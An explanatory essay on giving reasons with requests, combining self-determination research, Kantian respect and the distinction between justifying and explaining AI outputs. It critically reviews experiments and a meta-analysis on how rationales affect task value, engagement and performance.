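# Giving Reasons to Persuade: Rationales in Self-Determination Research, Kantian Respect, and AI Explanations

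## What a rationale is, and the two traditions that study it

A rationale is a reason a speaker gives, along with a request, for why the requested action is worthwhile. Suppose a new technician in a hospital laboratory has the dull job of writing the date, the patient number and the technician's initials on every sample tube. A supervisor could give an order ("Label every tube") or make a threat ("Label every tube or I'll report you"). To make a request with a rationale, the supervisor could say, "Please label every tube, because unlabeled tubes look identical and a patient could get the wrong result if they are mixed up."

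Any of these sentences might get the technician to label the tubes, but the rationale also gives them something to assess. They can ask whether mix-ups really happen, or answer that the barcode already prevents them. The supervisor's choice of words raises a practical question and a moral one. The practical question is whether the technician labels more tubes, or labels them more carefully, when given a reason than under an order or a threat. Psychologists who work in self-determination theory have studied this for decades. The moral question is whether the supervisor owes the technician a reason regardless of its effect. That question belongs to ethics, and above all to the tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant.

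### Self-determination theory

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory together at the University of Rochester. As Ryan and Deci (2019) recount in *Brick by Brick*, behaviourists had long concentrated on how rewards and punishments control what people do. In the 1970s Deci turned instead to intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting in itself. In the 1980s the two extended the theory to extrinsic motivation, which means doing something for a separate outcome. Labelling tubes is extrinsically motivated for nearly everyone. Rationales are mainly useful for tasks like this, because people seldom need a reason to do what they already enjoy.

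The theory rests on three psychological needs. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) describes autonomy as a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions, competence as a feeling of mastery, and relatedness as a sense of belonging and connection. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) compares these needs to a plant's need for water, because people who go without one of them fare worse whether or not they consciously value it.

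Autonomy is the easiest of the three to misunderstand. Deci and Ryan (1987), in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, explain it as an inner endorsement of one's actions, not as independence. Some cross-cultural psychologists have argued that autonomy matters little where people put duty to the group first, but Ryan and Deci reply that a person can do a duty or go along with their parents willingly. Autonomy doesn't require several options either, because someone with only one can still accept its value. Acting intentionally is not enough to make someone autonomous. In an example from the 1987 paper, a patient who follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference to the therapist's authority acts intentionally, but not autonomously until they grasp the suggestion as their own solution. A technician who labels tubes only because the supervisor sounded sure would be in much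 the same position.

The theory distinguishes four kinds of regulation, or kinds of reason that can keep a person working at an extrinsic task. They range from doing the task because one must to doing it because one believes in it. The grading in the last column follows *Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* (Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues, 2017).

| Kind of regulation | What moves the person | What the technician might say | Internalization |
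|---|---|---|---|
| External | Rewards, punishments or orders | "The supervisor checks the racks on Fridays." | None |
| Introjected | Guilt, shame or an inner "should" | "I'd feel like a slob if I skipped one." | Partial |
| Identified | Personal acceptance that the activity matters | "Labels stop mix-ups, and mix-ups hurt people." | Full |
| Integrated | That acceptance, in harmony with the person's other values | "I took this job to look after patients, and this is part of it." | Fullest |

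Internalization is the process by which a person takes on an outside demand and comes to hold the reason for it as their own. According to this theory, people do this themselves, and readily. A supervisor can help or hinder the process but cannot do it for the technician.

The difference between introjected and identified regulation matters most for rationales, and an observer can easily miss it. Both technicians label every tube with nobody watching, but the one with introjected regulation has taken in the demand without accepting it. Deci and Ryan borrow the therapist Fritz Perls's image of swallowing a rule whole without digesting it. The technician now supplies the consequences that the supervisor used to, by feeling guilt or pride. Researchers therefore class introjected regulation with external regulation as "controlled", and identified with integrated regulation as "autonomous". The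 theory predicts that controlled behaviour will be less stable. External regulation should fade once the Friday checks stop, and introjected regulation should last somewhat longer, but with inner conflict. Compliance, meaning doing what was asked, looks the same in all four rows of the table.

Even integrated regulation remains extrinsic. The technician who sees labelling as part of caring for patients still does it for their sake, and may find it as tedious as ever. People do not have to move through the four kinds in order, and they often act from several at once. Vansteenkiste and colleagues stress that internalization does not have to begin with pressure. Teachers often believe that it does, and push pupils in the hope that they will come to value the work later. The researchers know of no evidence that pressured behaviour becomes willing by itself once the pressure ends.

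Researchers mostly identify the kind of regulation by asking people about their reasons. In a method that Ryan and his colleague James Connell published in 1989, people read a list of possible reasons for an action, such as doing their homework, and rate how true each one is of them. Each kind of regulation gets its own score, and researchers can also combine the scores into a single index of relative autonomy. Experiments often use a related measure, perceived self-determination, which is a person's own report of having acted willingly and not because someone else wanted it. These measures record how people understood their own actions, but they don't test whether the reasons people accepted were good ones.

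Autonomy support is a way of making requests that, according to the theory, helps internalization. Ryan and Deci describe autonomy-supportive teachers as starting from the students' perspective, offering meaningful choices where they can, and giving a meaningful rationale when they require something. For dull tasks, Vansteenkiste and colleagues add using inviting language instead of "you must" and being willing to hear complaints without arguing them away. In the laboratory, the supervisor might admit that labelling is tedious, explain about the mix-ups, and let the technician decide whether to label tubes one by one or in batches. A controlling supervisor presses for the result and takes no interest in the technician's perspective.

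Supporting autonomy does not mean being lenient. Self-determination theory treats clear expectations and consistent rules as a separate matter, called structure, and a supervisor can insist on labels in a supportive or a controlling way. Much depends on how the listener interprets the words. Deci and Ryan call the meaning a person gives to an event, such as a reward, a deadline or a demand, its "functional significance", and they hold that this meaning determines the behaviour that follows more than the event itself does. A rationale is also such an event, so a technician can hear the sentence about mix-ups as information or as further pressure.

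### The Kantian idea of respect

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), Kant, writing in the eighteenth century, took persons to be beings with rational and autonomous wills. They can judge that something is worth pursuing without simply following instinct or desire, and they can govern themselves by moral laws that their own reason recognises. This capacity gives every person dignity, a worth that doesn't shrink when someone reasons or behaves badly. Everyone else must respect that dignity, and Kant's Formula of Humanity expresses this by forbidding anyone to treat a person merely as a means. Some later philosophers have drawn the consequence most relevant to rationales, that respecting people involves engaging with them as persons "to be reasoned with", and not as instruments or obstacles. On that view, the technician's ability to weigh the point about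 mix-ups already matters to how the supervisor should speak, before anyone counts the tubes. Kant uses "autonomy" to mean a capacity for moral self-government, whereas Deci and Ryan use it to mean an experience that circumstances can strengthen or weaken.

### Three senses of "reason"

Both traditions talk about reasons, as do engineers, but the word "reason" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them using examples that involve a finance minister and a murder.

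A normative reason is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that fact is a normative reason for the minister to introduce it. A motivating reason is a consideration for which someone actually acts. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still count in favour of the tax, but it wouldn't be her reason for introducing it.

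An explanatory reason accounts for why something happened. It need not favour the act or have figured in the agent's thinking. Othello kills Desdemona, though nothing favours his doing so. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but she has been faithful, and the fact that explains the killing is that he believes she hasn't. In everyday speech, people also use "reason" in this sense for events that aren't actions, where it just means cause. The reason a centrifuge stopped was a blown fuse, and the reason a credit-scoring program produced a low score may have been a postcode.

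The reason a person offers can differ from the reasons that move the speaker and the listener, even when nobody says anything false. A supervisor who asks a technician to label tubes may give a normative reason, the danger of mix-ups. The supervisor's motivating reason for raising it today may be that inspectors are coming on Monday. The technician may agree with the rationale but label the tubes only for fear of the Friday check.

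Normative reasons can also conflict. For example, a person has a reason to tell a joke if it is funny and a reason not to if it will embarrass someone in the room. Philosophers call such reasons *pro tanto*, meaning that each carries some weight but does not settle the matter by itself. A speaker can therefore give a true and relevant reason while leaving out a weightier one on the other side, which makes it harder to define manipulation as the opposite of giving reasons.

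### What an AI explanation can be for

When a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and the applicant asks why, an answer can justify the refusal, for example by pointing out that the applicant's income would not cover the repayments. An answer can also report how the software reached its output, by stating which items in the application pushed the score below the threshold and by how much.

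*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system actually made it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of research on explainable AI ("XAI"), defines justifications as good reasons for a decision and explanations as the actual reasons. In terms of the earlier distinction, a justification offers normative reasons and a report of the system's workings offers causes. We can give either one without settling whether software has motivating reasons of its own.

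Sometimes the same answer both explains an output and justifies it, because the factors that produced the output were also good grounds for it. The critique holds that in explainable AI, explanation and justification very often differ. It describes programs that "explain" a model's prediction with no information about the model except that prediction. Such a program may find sensible grounds for the prediction, but it cannot check whether they played any part in producing it. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the output.

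*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, traces the distinction between justifying a recommendation and explaining it to XPLAIN, one of the first systems to separate the two, which William Swartout described in 1983. The review warns that a justification can deceive. It gives the example of a medical system that tells users the best physicians in the country supplied its input. That might persuade a hospital to adopt the system without teaching anyone its strengths or weaknesses. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that AI researchers still have no agreed definitions of "explanation" and "justification", and in ordinary usage "explanation" covers both.

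People also disagree about which job matters more. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that justification does. A refused customer needs the facts of the case, the legal and contractual terms that apply, and an argument connecting them, not the model's formulae or numerical weights. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* argues that the purpose of explainable AI is to make the model's mechanism more transparent, not to persuade people that the system is good. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the first concerns what a bank should tell a customer and the second concerns what a research field should produce. But a customer who suspects that their postcode led to the refusal would also want to know how the model reached its decision.

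Companies that build recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, may want something different from an explanation. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cites a widely used list of seven goals for such explanations, including transparency and persuasiveness, which it defines as convincing users to consider particular items. Suppose a streaming service recommends a film "because you enjoy slow crime dramas". The viewer does enjoy them, and that is a good reason to watch the film. But the viewer would see the same explanation whether the film was ranked first for that reason or because its studio paid for the placement.

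## What experiments found when a request came with a reason

To test whether a rationale changes anything, researchers need a task too dull to do for pleasure, a believable reason for doing it, and a comparison group given the task without the reason. Three well-known experiments used dots of light on a screen, a lesson in conversational Chinese, and six pages on correlation coefficients. People who heard a good reason generally thought the task more worthwhile, but the evidence that they worked harder is weaker. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the reason, because researchers usually gave it along with sympathy and polite wording.

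### Dots of light

In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) gave people a very boring task. Participants searched a computer screen for dots of light that appeared at random and pressed a key whenever they saw one. Some were first told that earlier participants had learned something about their own concentration from the task, and that air traffic controllers trained on something similar. This rationale would give anyone who believed it some reason to do the task, though it wouldn't make the task more fun.

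The researchers also varied whether the experimenter acknowledged that participants might find the task boring, and whether the experimenter used language that implied a choice or language that pressured them. Each of the three factors could be present or absent, giving eight possible combinations. The researchers could therefore compare people who heard the same tone and differed only in whether they heard a reason. The later experiments on Chinese and statistics do not allow that comparison.

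After the task, the experimenter left participants alone for a free-choice period, when they could continue with the dots or do something else. The researchers recorded how long they continued. Psychologists often use this measure to find out whether people enjoy an activity. Participants were unlikely to enjoy this one, so Deci and his colleagues took the extra time as a sign of internalization, meaning that participants were now motivating themselves to do the task.

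Participants who received only the rationale rated the task as more important, but they did not feel more self-determined or engage with it more. The equivalent in the hospital laboratory would be a technician who accepts that mix-ups are dangerous but still feels ordered about and labels no more tubes than before. Jang (2008), in *Supporting Students' Motivation, Engagement, and Learning During an Uninteresting Activity*, reports that autonomous motivation and engagement were both low when the experimenter gave the reason in controlling language and did not acknowledge the boredom, but relatively high when the experimenter used gentler language and did acknowledge it.

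Deci and his coauthors credited the rationale to different degrees in different papers. The 1994 paper lists it among three factors that promote internalization. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996), in *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning*, mention only the other two when they describe the same result. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991), who discussed the experiment before its publication, counted understanding an activity's personal usefulness as one of the conditions for internalization. But they doubted that information about outcomes was enough by itself, because people acquire values only by "feeling free enough to accept them as one's own".

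### Why the researchers suspected introjection

Some participants in the more controlling conditions also kept working on the dots during the free-choice period. Judged by time alone, they would have counted as successes, so the researchers looked at how that time related to what participants reported about their experience.

In the supportive conditions, participants who carried on longest tended to report the most choice, the most enjoyment and the strongest sense that the activity mattered to them. In the controlling conditions, this relation was reversed. Participants there were presumably not persisting because they had accepted the task's value, since those who valued it least tended to persist longest. External regulation was also an unlikely explanation, because the experimenter had left and had offered no reward for continuing. That left some kind of inner pressure, and Deci and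 his colleagues concluded that these participants had introjected the demand.

This is an argument by elimination, and nobody measured guilt or shame directly. A participant who hated the dots might have continued because they suspected the computer was still keeping count, which would be external regulation. Simply getting more fed up with a boring task over time does not explain the negative relation, because the relation would then have been negative in the supportive conditions too, and it was positive.

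There is also independent evidence that people can persist at a task without enjoying it or feeling free. *Ego-involved persistence* describes three experiments that compared "task-involved" participants with "ego-involved" ones, whose sense of their own worth depended on doing well. In the first two, the ego-involved participants did not report the enjoyment and sense of choice that normally go with voluntary persistence. In the third, they tended to continue longer than task-involved participants when nobody told them how they had done, and to stop sooner when they heard that they had done well. One would expect this of people who were trying to prove something, since hearing that they had done well would remove that reason to continue. The experiments did not test rationales, but they make the introjection reading of the dots experiment more believable.

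### A lesson in Chinese

Watching for dots is rare outside a laboratory, so the next step was to test a task more like schoolwork. In *Providing a Rationale in an Autonomy-Supportive Way*, Reeve, Jang and colleagues (2002) asked trainee teachers, divided into four groups of 35, to learn some conversational Chinese.

The researchers gave one group no reason to learn the material. They told a second group to learn it because there would be a test, and told a third that they ought to learn it. They told the fourth group that the lesson could give them a useful new teaching skill, in language that avoided pressure and acknowledged that they might not find it interesting. In the theory's terms, the test corresponds to external regulation, "ought" to introjected regulation, and the useful skill to identified regulation.

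According to Jang's later summary, trainees who received the supportive rationale put in more effort than trainees who received none. To find out why, Reeve and his colleagues used a mediation model, a statistical method for estimating whether one thing affects another by way of something in between. They tested identification as the link between rationale and effort, measuring it by combining how important people thought the lesson was with how self-determined they felt while doing it. As they had predicted, the rationale went with more identification, and more identification went with more effort.

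In the first step on that path, the rationale accounted for 7% of the variation in identification, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26. Most of the differences between trainees therefore came from measurement error and other factors, perhaps how they felt about languages or how tired they were. An effect of 7% is respectable for a few sentences of instruction, but it does not suggest that a good reason reliably makes a reluctant student willing.

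A second study in the same paper found no significant difference in effort. The original difference could have been a fluke, but small experiments also often miss real effects. With two groups of 35 people, researchers have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a true medium-sized difference. They would expect mixed results whether rationales raise effort somewhat or raise it only some of the time.

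The design has a more serious problem. The successful group differed from the group given no reason in at least three ways: they heard a reason, gentle language and an acknowledgment that the lesson might be dull. They differed from the "test" and "ought" groups in both the content of the reason and the tone. If the successful group tried harder, any one of these differences might be responsible, or all of them might be needed.

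A supervisor who has always said "Label every tube" might one day say, "I know this is tedious, and you can do it in whatever order suits you, but unlabelled tubes look identical and we could mix up two patients." If the technician becomes more careful, the supervisor can fairly conclude that the new speech works better than the old one. The supervisor would have to give the same speech without the warning about patients to learn whether the reason helped, and give the same reason curtly to learn whether the tone did. Reeve and his colleagues were open about testing a package, and their title includes the words "in an autonomy-supportive way." Because their experiment tested the reason and the tone together, it can't prove that giving reasons increases effort, although some people cite it as proof.

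Bundling made some sense because the rationale had done little on its own in the dots experiment, but researchers disagree about how much help it needed. Reeve and his colleagues described the 1994 result as showing that either controlling language or a missing acknowledgement is enough to undermine the rationale. In Jang's later summary, it takes both. On the first reading, a supervisor who speaks politely but never admits that the job is tedious should expect little from giving a reason, whereas on Jang's, politeness might be enough.

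### A lesson in statistics

Jang's own experiment is the most informative of the three about what people did, partly because observers scored their behaviour during the lesson. Jang also published enough numbers for readers to check the reasoning.

The participants, 136 undergraduates training to be teachers, spent 20 minutes studying six pages about correlation from an introductory statistics textbook. Jang deliberately kept the presentation monotonous, and 32 other people who tried the lesson beforehand gave it an average of 2.17 out of 7 for interest. All the participants read a short instruction asking them to study the material as they would any assigned text. Sixty-nine of them also read a rationale, which said that earlier participants had become more reflective teachers through learning about correlations, that correlations help people see relationships "that the naked eye might miss",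 and that research on schools and teaching is full of them. A separate group of 35 people had already rated this text as fairly convincing, at 5.78 out of 7.

Two raters sat in the corner of the room and scored each participant's attention, effort and persistence, once for the first ten minutes and once for the last ten. The raters did not know who had received the rationale. Participants then filled in a questionnaire and took an unannounced test.

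| Measure | Without rationale | With rationale | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived importance (1–7) | 3.89 | 4.66 | 0.71 |
| Perceived autonomy (1–7) | 4.28 | 4.87 | 0.55 |
| Engagement, first ten minutes (1–7) | 5.44 | 5.86 | 0.44 |
| Engagement, last ten minutes (1–7) | 3.70 | 4.72 | 0.64 |
| Conceptual questions right (out of 7) | 5.27 | 5.87 | 0.39 |
| Factual questions right (out of 7) | 5.70 | 6.07 | Not significant |

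The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5, the average person in the higher group scores above roughly 69% of the other group, so the groups overlap a great deal.

Engagement fell by 1.74 points between the two halves of the lesson among participants without the rationale, and by 1.14 points among those who received it. The rationale seems to have slowed the decline more than it raised initial engagement, which is useful to know when a dull task lasts longer than ten minutes.

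The result for learning is less clear than it looks. Jang had predicted that the rationale would improve conceptual understanding but not substantially affect memory for facts. This prediction came from earlier experiments on pressure. In one that Deci, Ryan and Williams describe, children aged about ten read a passage. Some had been told to expect a graded test on it, some expected ungraded questions about it, and the rest expected only to be asked how interesting and difficult they found it. The children who expected grades understood the passage less well than the others. They memorised more than the group that expected no questions on the content, but a week later they had forgotten enough to lose that advantage.

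Jang's test scores fit this pattern only loosely. Participants with the rationale got an average of 0.60 more conceptual questions and 0.37 more factual questions right. The factual gain missed the strict threshold Jang had set to account for running several tests, though it would have passed an ordinary one-tailed test at the 5% level. With only seven questions of each type, this is weak evidence that the rationale helped understanding but not memory, and it may have helped both a little.

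### Three explanations of the same result

Jang compared three models of why rationales help. The identified regulation model comes from self-determination theory and is essentially the one that Reeve and his colleagues had tested. In this model, people accept the value of the lesson, which leads them to engage with it and so learn. The interest regulation model comes from work by Carol Sansone and her colleagues. In this model, people who have a good enough reason to get through a dull task look for ways to make it bearable. A student might set a time goal, pretend to be teaching the material to someone, or draw a diagram. The third model included both processes.

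Participants given the rationale reported using more of these strategies. But when Jang put both explanations into the same model, identified regulation predicted engagement (coefficient 0.32) and the strategies added almost nothing (0.02). Jang concluded that people engaged because they had accepted the value of the lesson, and that the strategies mainly made it more pleasant.

That conclusion may well be right, but the experiment supports it less firmly than Jang suggests. All three models fitted the data equally well. Identified regulation and interest regulation were also strongly correlated (0.79), so the students who valued the lesson were largely the same students who had found ways to make it more interesting. When two possible causes overlap that much, it is hard to estimate their separate effects, and a fairly small change in the data could shift the estimates.

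The order of measurement also complicates the causal interpretation. Participants reported how important and self-determined the lesson had felt only after they had finished it and raters had scored their engagement. In the model, importance causes engagement, but a student who has just worked hard for 20 minutes might decide that the material must have been worth the effort.

Even if the assumed order is correct, the coefficients suggest that identification was only part of the explanation. In the model for identified regulation alone, the coefficient was 0.42 from the rationale to identification and 0.33 from identification to engagement, which multiply to an indirect effect of about 0.14. The direct effect of the rationale on engagement, which bypasses identification, had a coefficient of 0.19. Jang set the direct effect aside because it was not statistically significant. However, a study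 of 136 people could well miss a real effect, and the best estimate was that the direct effect was larger than the indirect one.

One possible direct route is that some participants simply did as they were asked. The rationale ended by saying that this was why they were "being asked to concentrate, persevere, and try hard on the lesson". The comparison group read no such request. The raters then scored attention, persistence and effort, which are almost exactly what the request had named.

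As is usual in this research, the rationale also came with sympathy and wording that avoided pressure. Participants read that learning about correlations "may not be much fun for some of you" and that it was understandable if they were not interested. Jang included these features deliberately, defining the treatment as a rationale delivered in an autonomy-supportive way, and noted that the experiment did not test the same reason in a controlling style. Because everything was in booklets, an experimenter could not treat one group more warmly than the other. But the experiment did not separate the effects of the reason, the sympathy and the request to try hard.

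In *The Benefits of Autonomy Support for Adolescents with Severe Emotional and Behavioral Problems*, Savard and colleagues (2013) taught teenagers in a residential centre how to solve problems with other people, either with or without autonomy support. The teenagers who received the support placed more value on the workshop, which suggests that the method can work in much harder settings than studies of cooperative undergraduates. But the rationale was again only one part of the support, so the result can't be attributed to it alone.

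### Pooling the experiments

Steingut, Patall and Trimble (2017) combined 23 experiments in *The Effect of Rationale on Motivation and Performance Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, which estimates an average effect across many studies. Combining experiments helps with small samples, since an experiment that narrowly misses significance still contributes to the average. It helps less when experiments bundle a reason with something else. If many of the original researchers gave their reasons in a sympathetic tone, for example, the average will include the effect of the sympathy.

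More recent syntheses are broader but do not settle how much the rationale contributes. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed the many meta-analyses of self-determination theory. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) treat giving a rationale as only one part of autonomy support. Patzak and Zhang (2025) combined studies of teachers, including unpublished dissertations, and found that autonomy support and structure were each associated with moderate to large gains in students' motivation and engagement. They also found that researchers define and measure the two in varied and overlapping ways. A teacher who scores high on autonomy support probably explains the point of exercises, but also does many other things students like. The 2017 meta-analysis therefore remains more relevant for estimating the effect of rationales.

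### What "it works" means on each measure

Steingut and her colleagues found that the answer depends heavily on what researchers measure.

| Measure | What researchers record | Average effect of a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Task value | How important or useful people say the task is | Medium increase |
| Perceived autonomy | How free and willing people say they felt | Medium increase |
| Autonomous motivation | How far people say they acted from interest or personal acceptance | No effect |
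| Perceived competence | How capable people say they felt | Decrease |
| Engagement | Effort, attention or persistence | Small increase |
| Performance | Test scores or quality of work | Small increase |

The increase in task value is the least surprising effect. A rationale is a statement that the task is worth doing, and people who have just read one tend to agree. In the dots experiment, the rationale raised task value even when it had no other effect. For the hospital supervisor, this would mean that the technician now thinks labels matter, which has some value but may not change how many tubes are labeled.

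People felt freer without becoming more autonomously motivated, and both results can be true because the two measures cover different things. Perceived autonomy concerns how the activity felt, and a typical item in Jang's questionnaire was "During the lesson, I felt free". Autonomous motivation concerns why people acted. A participant could feel free during the dots task and still accurately say that they did it because the experimenter had asked them to. Measures of autonomous motivation also usually include intrinsic interest, and it isn't obvious how a reason for doing something boring would make it more interesting. A scale that mixes interest with acceptance could therefore miss a real change in acceptance.

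Still, this result should somewhat worry self-determination theorists, who understand internalization as a change in people's reasons for acting. Reeve and Jang measured identification by combining perceived importance with perceived autonomy, the two measures on which rationales have the largest effects, rather than by asking people about their reasons. When researchers ask about motives more directly, the average effect disappears. The scales may not be sensitive enough, or one session may be too short for motives to change, but a rationale may also improve people's opinion of a task without changing why they do it.

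The fall in perceived competence is a drawback by the theory's own standards, because competence is one of its three basic needs. A likely explanation is that reasons make people more aware of what could go wrong. A technician who learns that a wrong label could harm a patient has more cause to wonder whether they are careful enough. Although people felt less capable, their performance rose slightly on average. Still, a supervisor with a nervous trainee might want to add some reassurance to the explanation.

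Employers and teachers probably care most about engagement, which improved slightly on average when a request came with a reason. But measuring engagement reveals little about the kind of motivation behind the extra effort. Deci, Ryan and Williams report a questionnaire study in which children who did schoolwork for introjected reasons and those who did it for identified reasons both tended to say they tried hard, and their parents tended to describe them as motivated. Introjected reasons were associated with anxiety and poor coping after failure, while identified reasons were associated with enjoyment and better coping. A rationale that made the technician label tubes out of guilt would therefore count as a success on this measure.

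Performance also improved only slightly, and the size of any practical benefit depends on the task. In Jang's experiment, the gain was about one extra correct answer out of 14 with the two halves of the test combined, which is a good result for two paragraphs of text. In the laboratory, where one wrong label in a thousand can matter, even a small improvement could justify the few seconds it takes to give the reason.

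All three of the main experiments measured their effects during or shortly after a single session, so they are a poor guide to whether the technician will still be labelling carefully in six months. The closest this literature comes to long-term evidence is Williams and Deci's study of medical students. Students who became more autonomous in their learning during a five-month course on interviewing patients also came to endorse the course's values more strongly, and the change was still evident two years later. But Williams and Deci followed how students responded to a whole course and its teachers, and did not give a reason to some students and withhold it from others.

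## What makes people accept a given reason as their own

The averages in the 2017 meta-analysis combine the effects of good and poor reasons. "Label every tube, because it's important" and "Label every tube, because we have two patients called Novak this week" are both rationales, but few technicians would react to them in the same way. Vansteenkiste and colleagues proposed that five features affect whether listeners accept a reason as their own. Three concern the reason itself: how specific it is, what kind of goal it appeals to, and whether it tells listeners anything new. The other two concern the setting: whether the speaker shows sympathy and avoids pressure, and whether listeners are given the reason or work it out themselves.

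All five reflect the idea that a reason has to matter to the listener. Some teachers justify a lesson by telling pupils that the authorities imposed the curriculum on teachers too. That may be the true explanation for the lesson, but it gives the pupils nothing to value. Telling the technician that head office insists would have the same problem.

According to the model, seeing the point of a task isn't enough either. A technician who likes the supervisor and is good at labelling might still do it only to please the supervisor or avoid feeling disloyal, which would be introjection. Vansteenkiste and colleagues cite Markland and Tobin's (2010) survey of women who exercised, in which introjected regulation was associated with feeling connected to others, while identified regulation was associated with satisfaction of all three needs, including autonomy.

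### Vague reasons and distant ones

The first feature is based on an experiment in a physical education class. Researchers told some students that a new activity, the martial-arts workout tae bo, was "important for their future", and told the others nothing about its importance. The students who were told it was important reported more introjected regulation, but they did not internalize the activity. Vansteenkiste and colleagues think the remark made students anxious and guilty about slacking without showing them what tae bo had to do with their lives.

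This result is more direct evidence than the dots experiment that a rationale can motivate people in the wrong way, because the researchers measured introjection instead of inferring it. It is weaker evidence that a rationale should be specific, because they compared a vague reason with no reason, not with a specific one. "Important for your future" is also distant and faintly threatening, and either quality might have caused the guilt.

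How close a reason is to the listener's present life may also matter. Canning and Harackiewicz (2015) found that students with little confidence responded better to reasons connected with daily life than to reasons about their later schooling and careers. *The Distinct Roles of Proximal and Distal Utility Values in Academic Behaviors*, which draws on Korean students, links near-term usefulness to academic decisions and to seeing the effort as less of a burden. It adds that students in Korea tend to place the value of studying in the future. A reason can be precise and still remote, such as "you'll need this for an exam in three years", so a speaker who follows the advice to be specific may still choose a poor reason.

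### Health, looks and money

Self-determination theorists divide goals into intrinsic ones, such as health, personal growth, close relationships and helping the community, and extrinsic ones, such as wealth, status and good looks. The labels are confusing because someone who exercises for their health has an intrinsic goal but is still extrinsically motivated.

According to the model, reasons should appeal to intrinsic goals. In three experiments, researchers asked children aged 11 and 12, some of them obese, to read a text during an ordinary class. They told some children that learning about the topic mattered for their health, and others that it mattered for looking attractive. The children who heard about health became more involved in the task, reported more autonomous motivation and understood the text better, but didn't memorise it any better. Their advantage was still there in a test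 four weeks later.

These experiments isolate the content of the reason better than most in this field because both groups heard one. But the comparison does not show whether the health reason helped or the appearance reason did harm. An overweight eleven-year-old told that a text matters for their looks may well spend the lesson thinking about their looks. However, researchers found similar differences among older students when they compared helping the community or developing oneself with gaining money or status, and appeals to money or status are less likely to hurt anyone's feelings.

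Adding a second reason can make the first less effective. In another experiment, researchers told some participants that reading about recycling would help them save money and contribute to the community, and gave others only one of these reasons. Those who heard both were less involved and performed worse than those who heard only about the community. The supervisor who adds "and it'll look good in your appraisal" might therefore weaken the point about patients.

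This result is odd if we think about reasons as philosophers do. Saving money and helping the community both count in favour of recycling, so together they ought to favour it more strongly than either does alone. But their effects on motivation did not add up. Vansteenkiste and colleagues conclude that people can see more uses in an activity without finding it more meaningful. Mentioning money might also have changed how listeners judged the speaker, by making the whole message sound like a sales pitch.

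### Telling people what they already know

Vansteenkiste and colleagues suspected that giving people a reason they already know does little good and may annoy them, but they knew of no study at the time that had tested this directly. They borrowed the phrase "hidden value" from Reeve, who advises teachers to point out a use of an activity that the teacher knows about and the student does not.

The gap matters because people in the best-known experiments received a reason for a task that was new to them. The technician has probably heard about mix-ups since the first week of training. Hearing about them again could sound like a reproach, whereas learning that the barcode scanner has started to misread labels would give them a new reason to consider.

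### Sympathy, wording and dull tasks

The fourth feature is what accompanies the reason. Steingut and her colleagues looked for moderators, circumstances that make an effect larger or smaller. According to Vansteenkiste and colleagues, rationales raised engagement more when the speaker also acknowledged that people might dislike the task, and there were signs of a larger effect on performance too. Rationales also had a larger effect on task value and engagement when the task was dull, as the theory would predict.

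The meta-analysis also separated autonomous rationales, which appeal to something the listener might personally value, from controlling ones, which appeal to things like tests or duty. Autonomous rationales had stronger effects on engagement, performance and autonomous motivation. This may partly explain why rationales had no effect on autonomous motivation on average. If the pooled experiments used both kinds, their effects could have cancelled out.

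These comparisons are less secure than the averages. Researchers assigned participants to hear a reason or not, but dull tasks and sympathetic wording were features of whole experiments, which weren't assigned. Experiments that included sympathy may have differed from the others in other ways. There were also only 23 experiments to divide up, so a few unusual ones could change the results.

Patall and others (2013) surveyed high-school students about whether their teachers gave reasons, offered choices, considered students' perspectives and showed interest in their opinions. Students who thought their teachers gave reasons valued the coursework more, even after controlling for the other practices. They also felt more autonomous, but this link disappeared with the same controls. The rationale on its own had a similar effect in the dots experiment. Reasons seem to affect mainly what people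 think of the task, while the other supportive practices affect how free they feel.

St. Germain, McKay and colleagues, in *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition*, tested whether feeling freer also leads to better work. In their study, 156 students learned to stack and unstack twelve plastic cups at speed. The students heard a recording before the first, eleventh and twenty-first of thirty practice attempts. One version made suggestions, expressed sympathy and ended with "You are free to begin when you wish." The other included the line "do what I tell you to do" and ended with "Begin." Everyone returned a day later for a test.

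The students who heard the gentler recording felt more autonomous, but they were no faster during practice or the next day, and they did not feel more competent or enjoy the task more. The researchers planned for enough participants to have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, which is a little below medium, and they accept that a smaller effect could exist. An earlier experiment with a modified cricket bowl found a benefit, but it had only 16 people in each group, and the supportive instructions also included an analogy that could have helped people learn the movement.

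Neither recording explained why anyone should want to stack cups, so the null result is evidence against an effect of the wording on performance but doesn't test rationales. The task also used a stopwatch and gave feedback after every attempt, which might make most people try hard however the instructions sound. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that performance will improve when perceived autonomy rises. A supervisor who softens their tone may make a technician happier without reducing labelling errors.

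### Who comes up with the reason

Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest that speakers might sometimes ask for a reason instead of giving one. The supervisor could ask, "Why do you think we label these?" and mention mix-ups only if the technician doesn't. *Components of engagement in saying-is-believing exercises* offers two explanations of why this might help. People who put a message into their own words have to think harder about what it means, and they connect it with memories about themselves, which are easier to recall.

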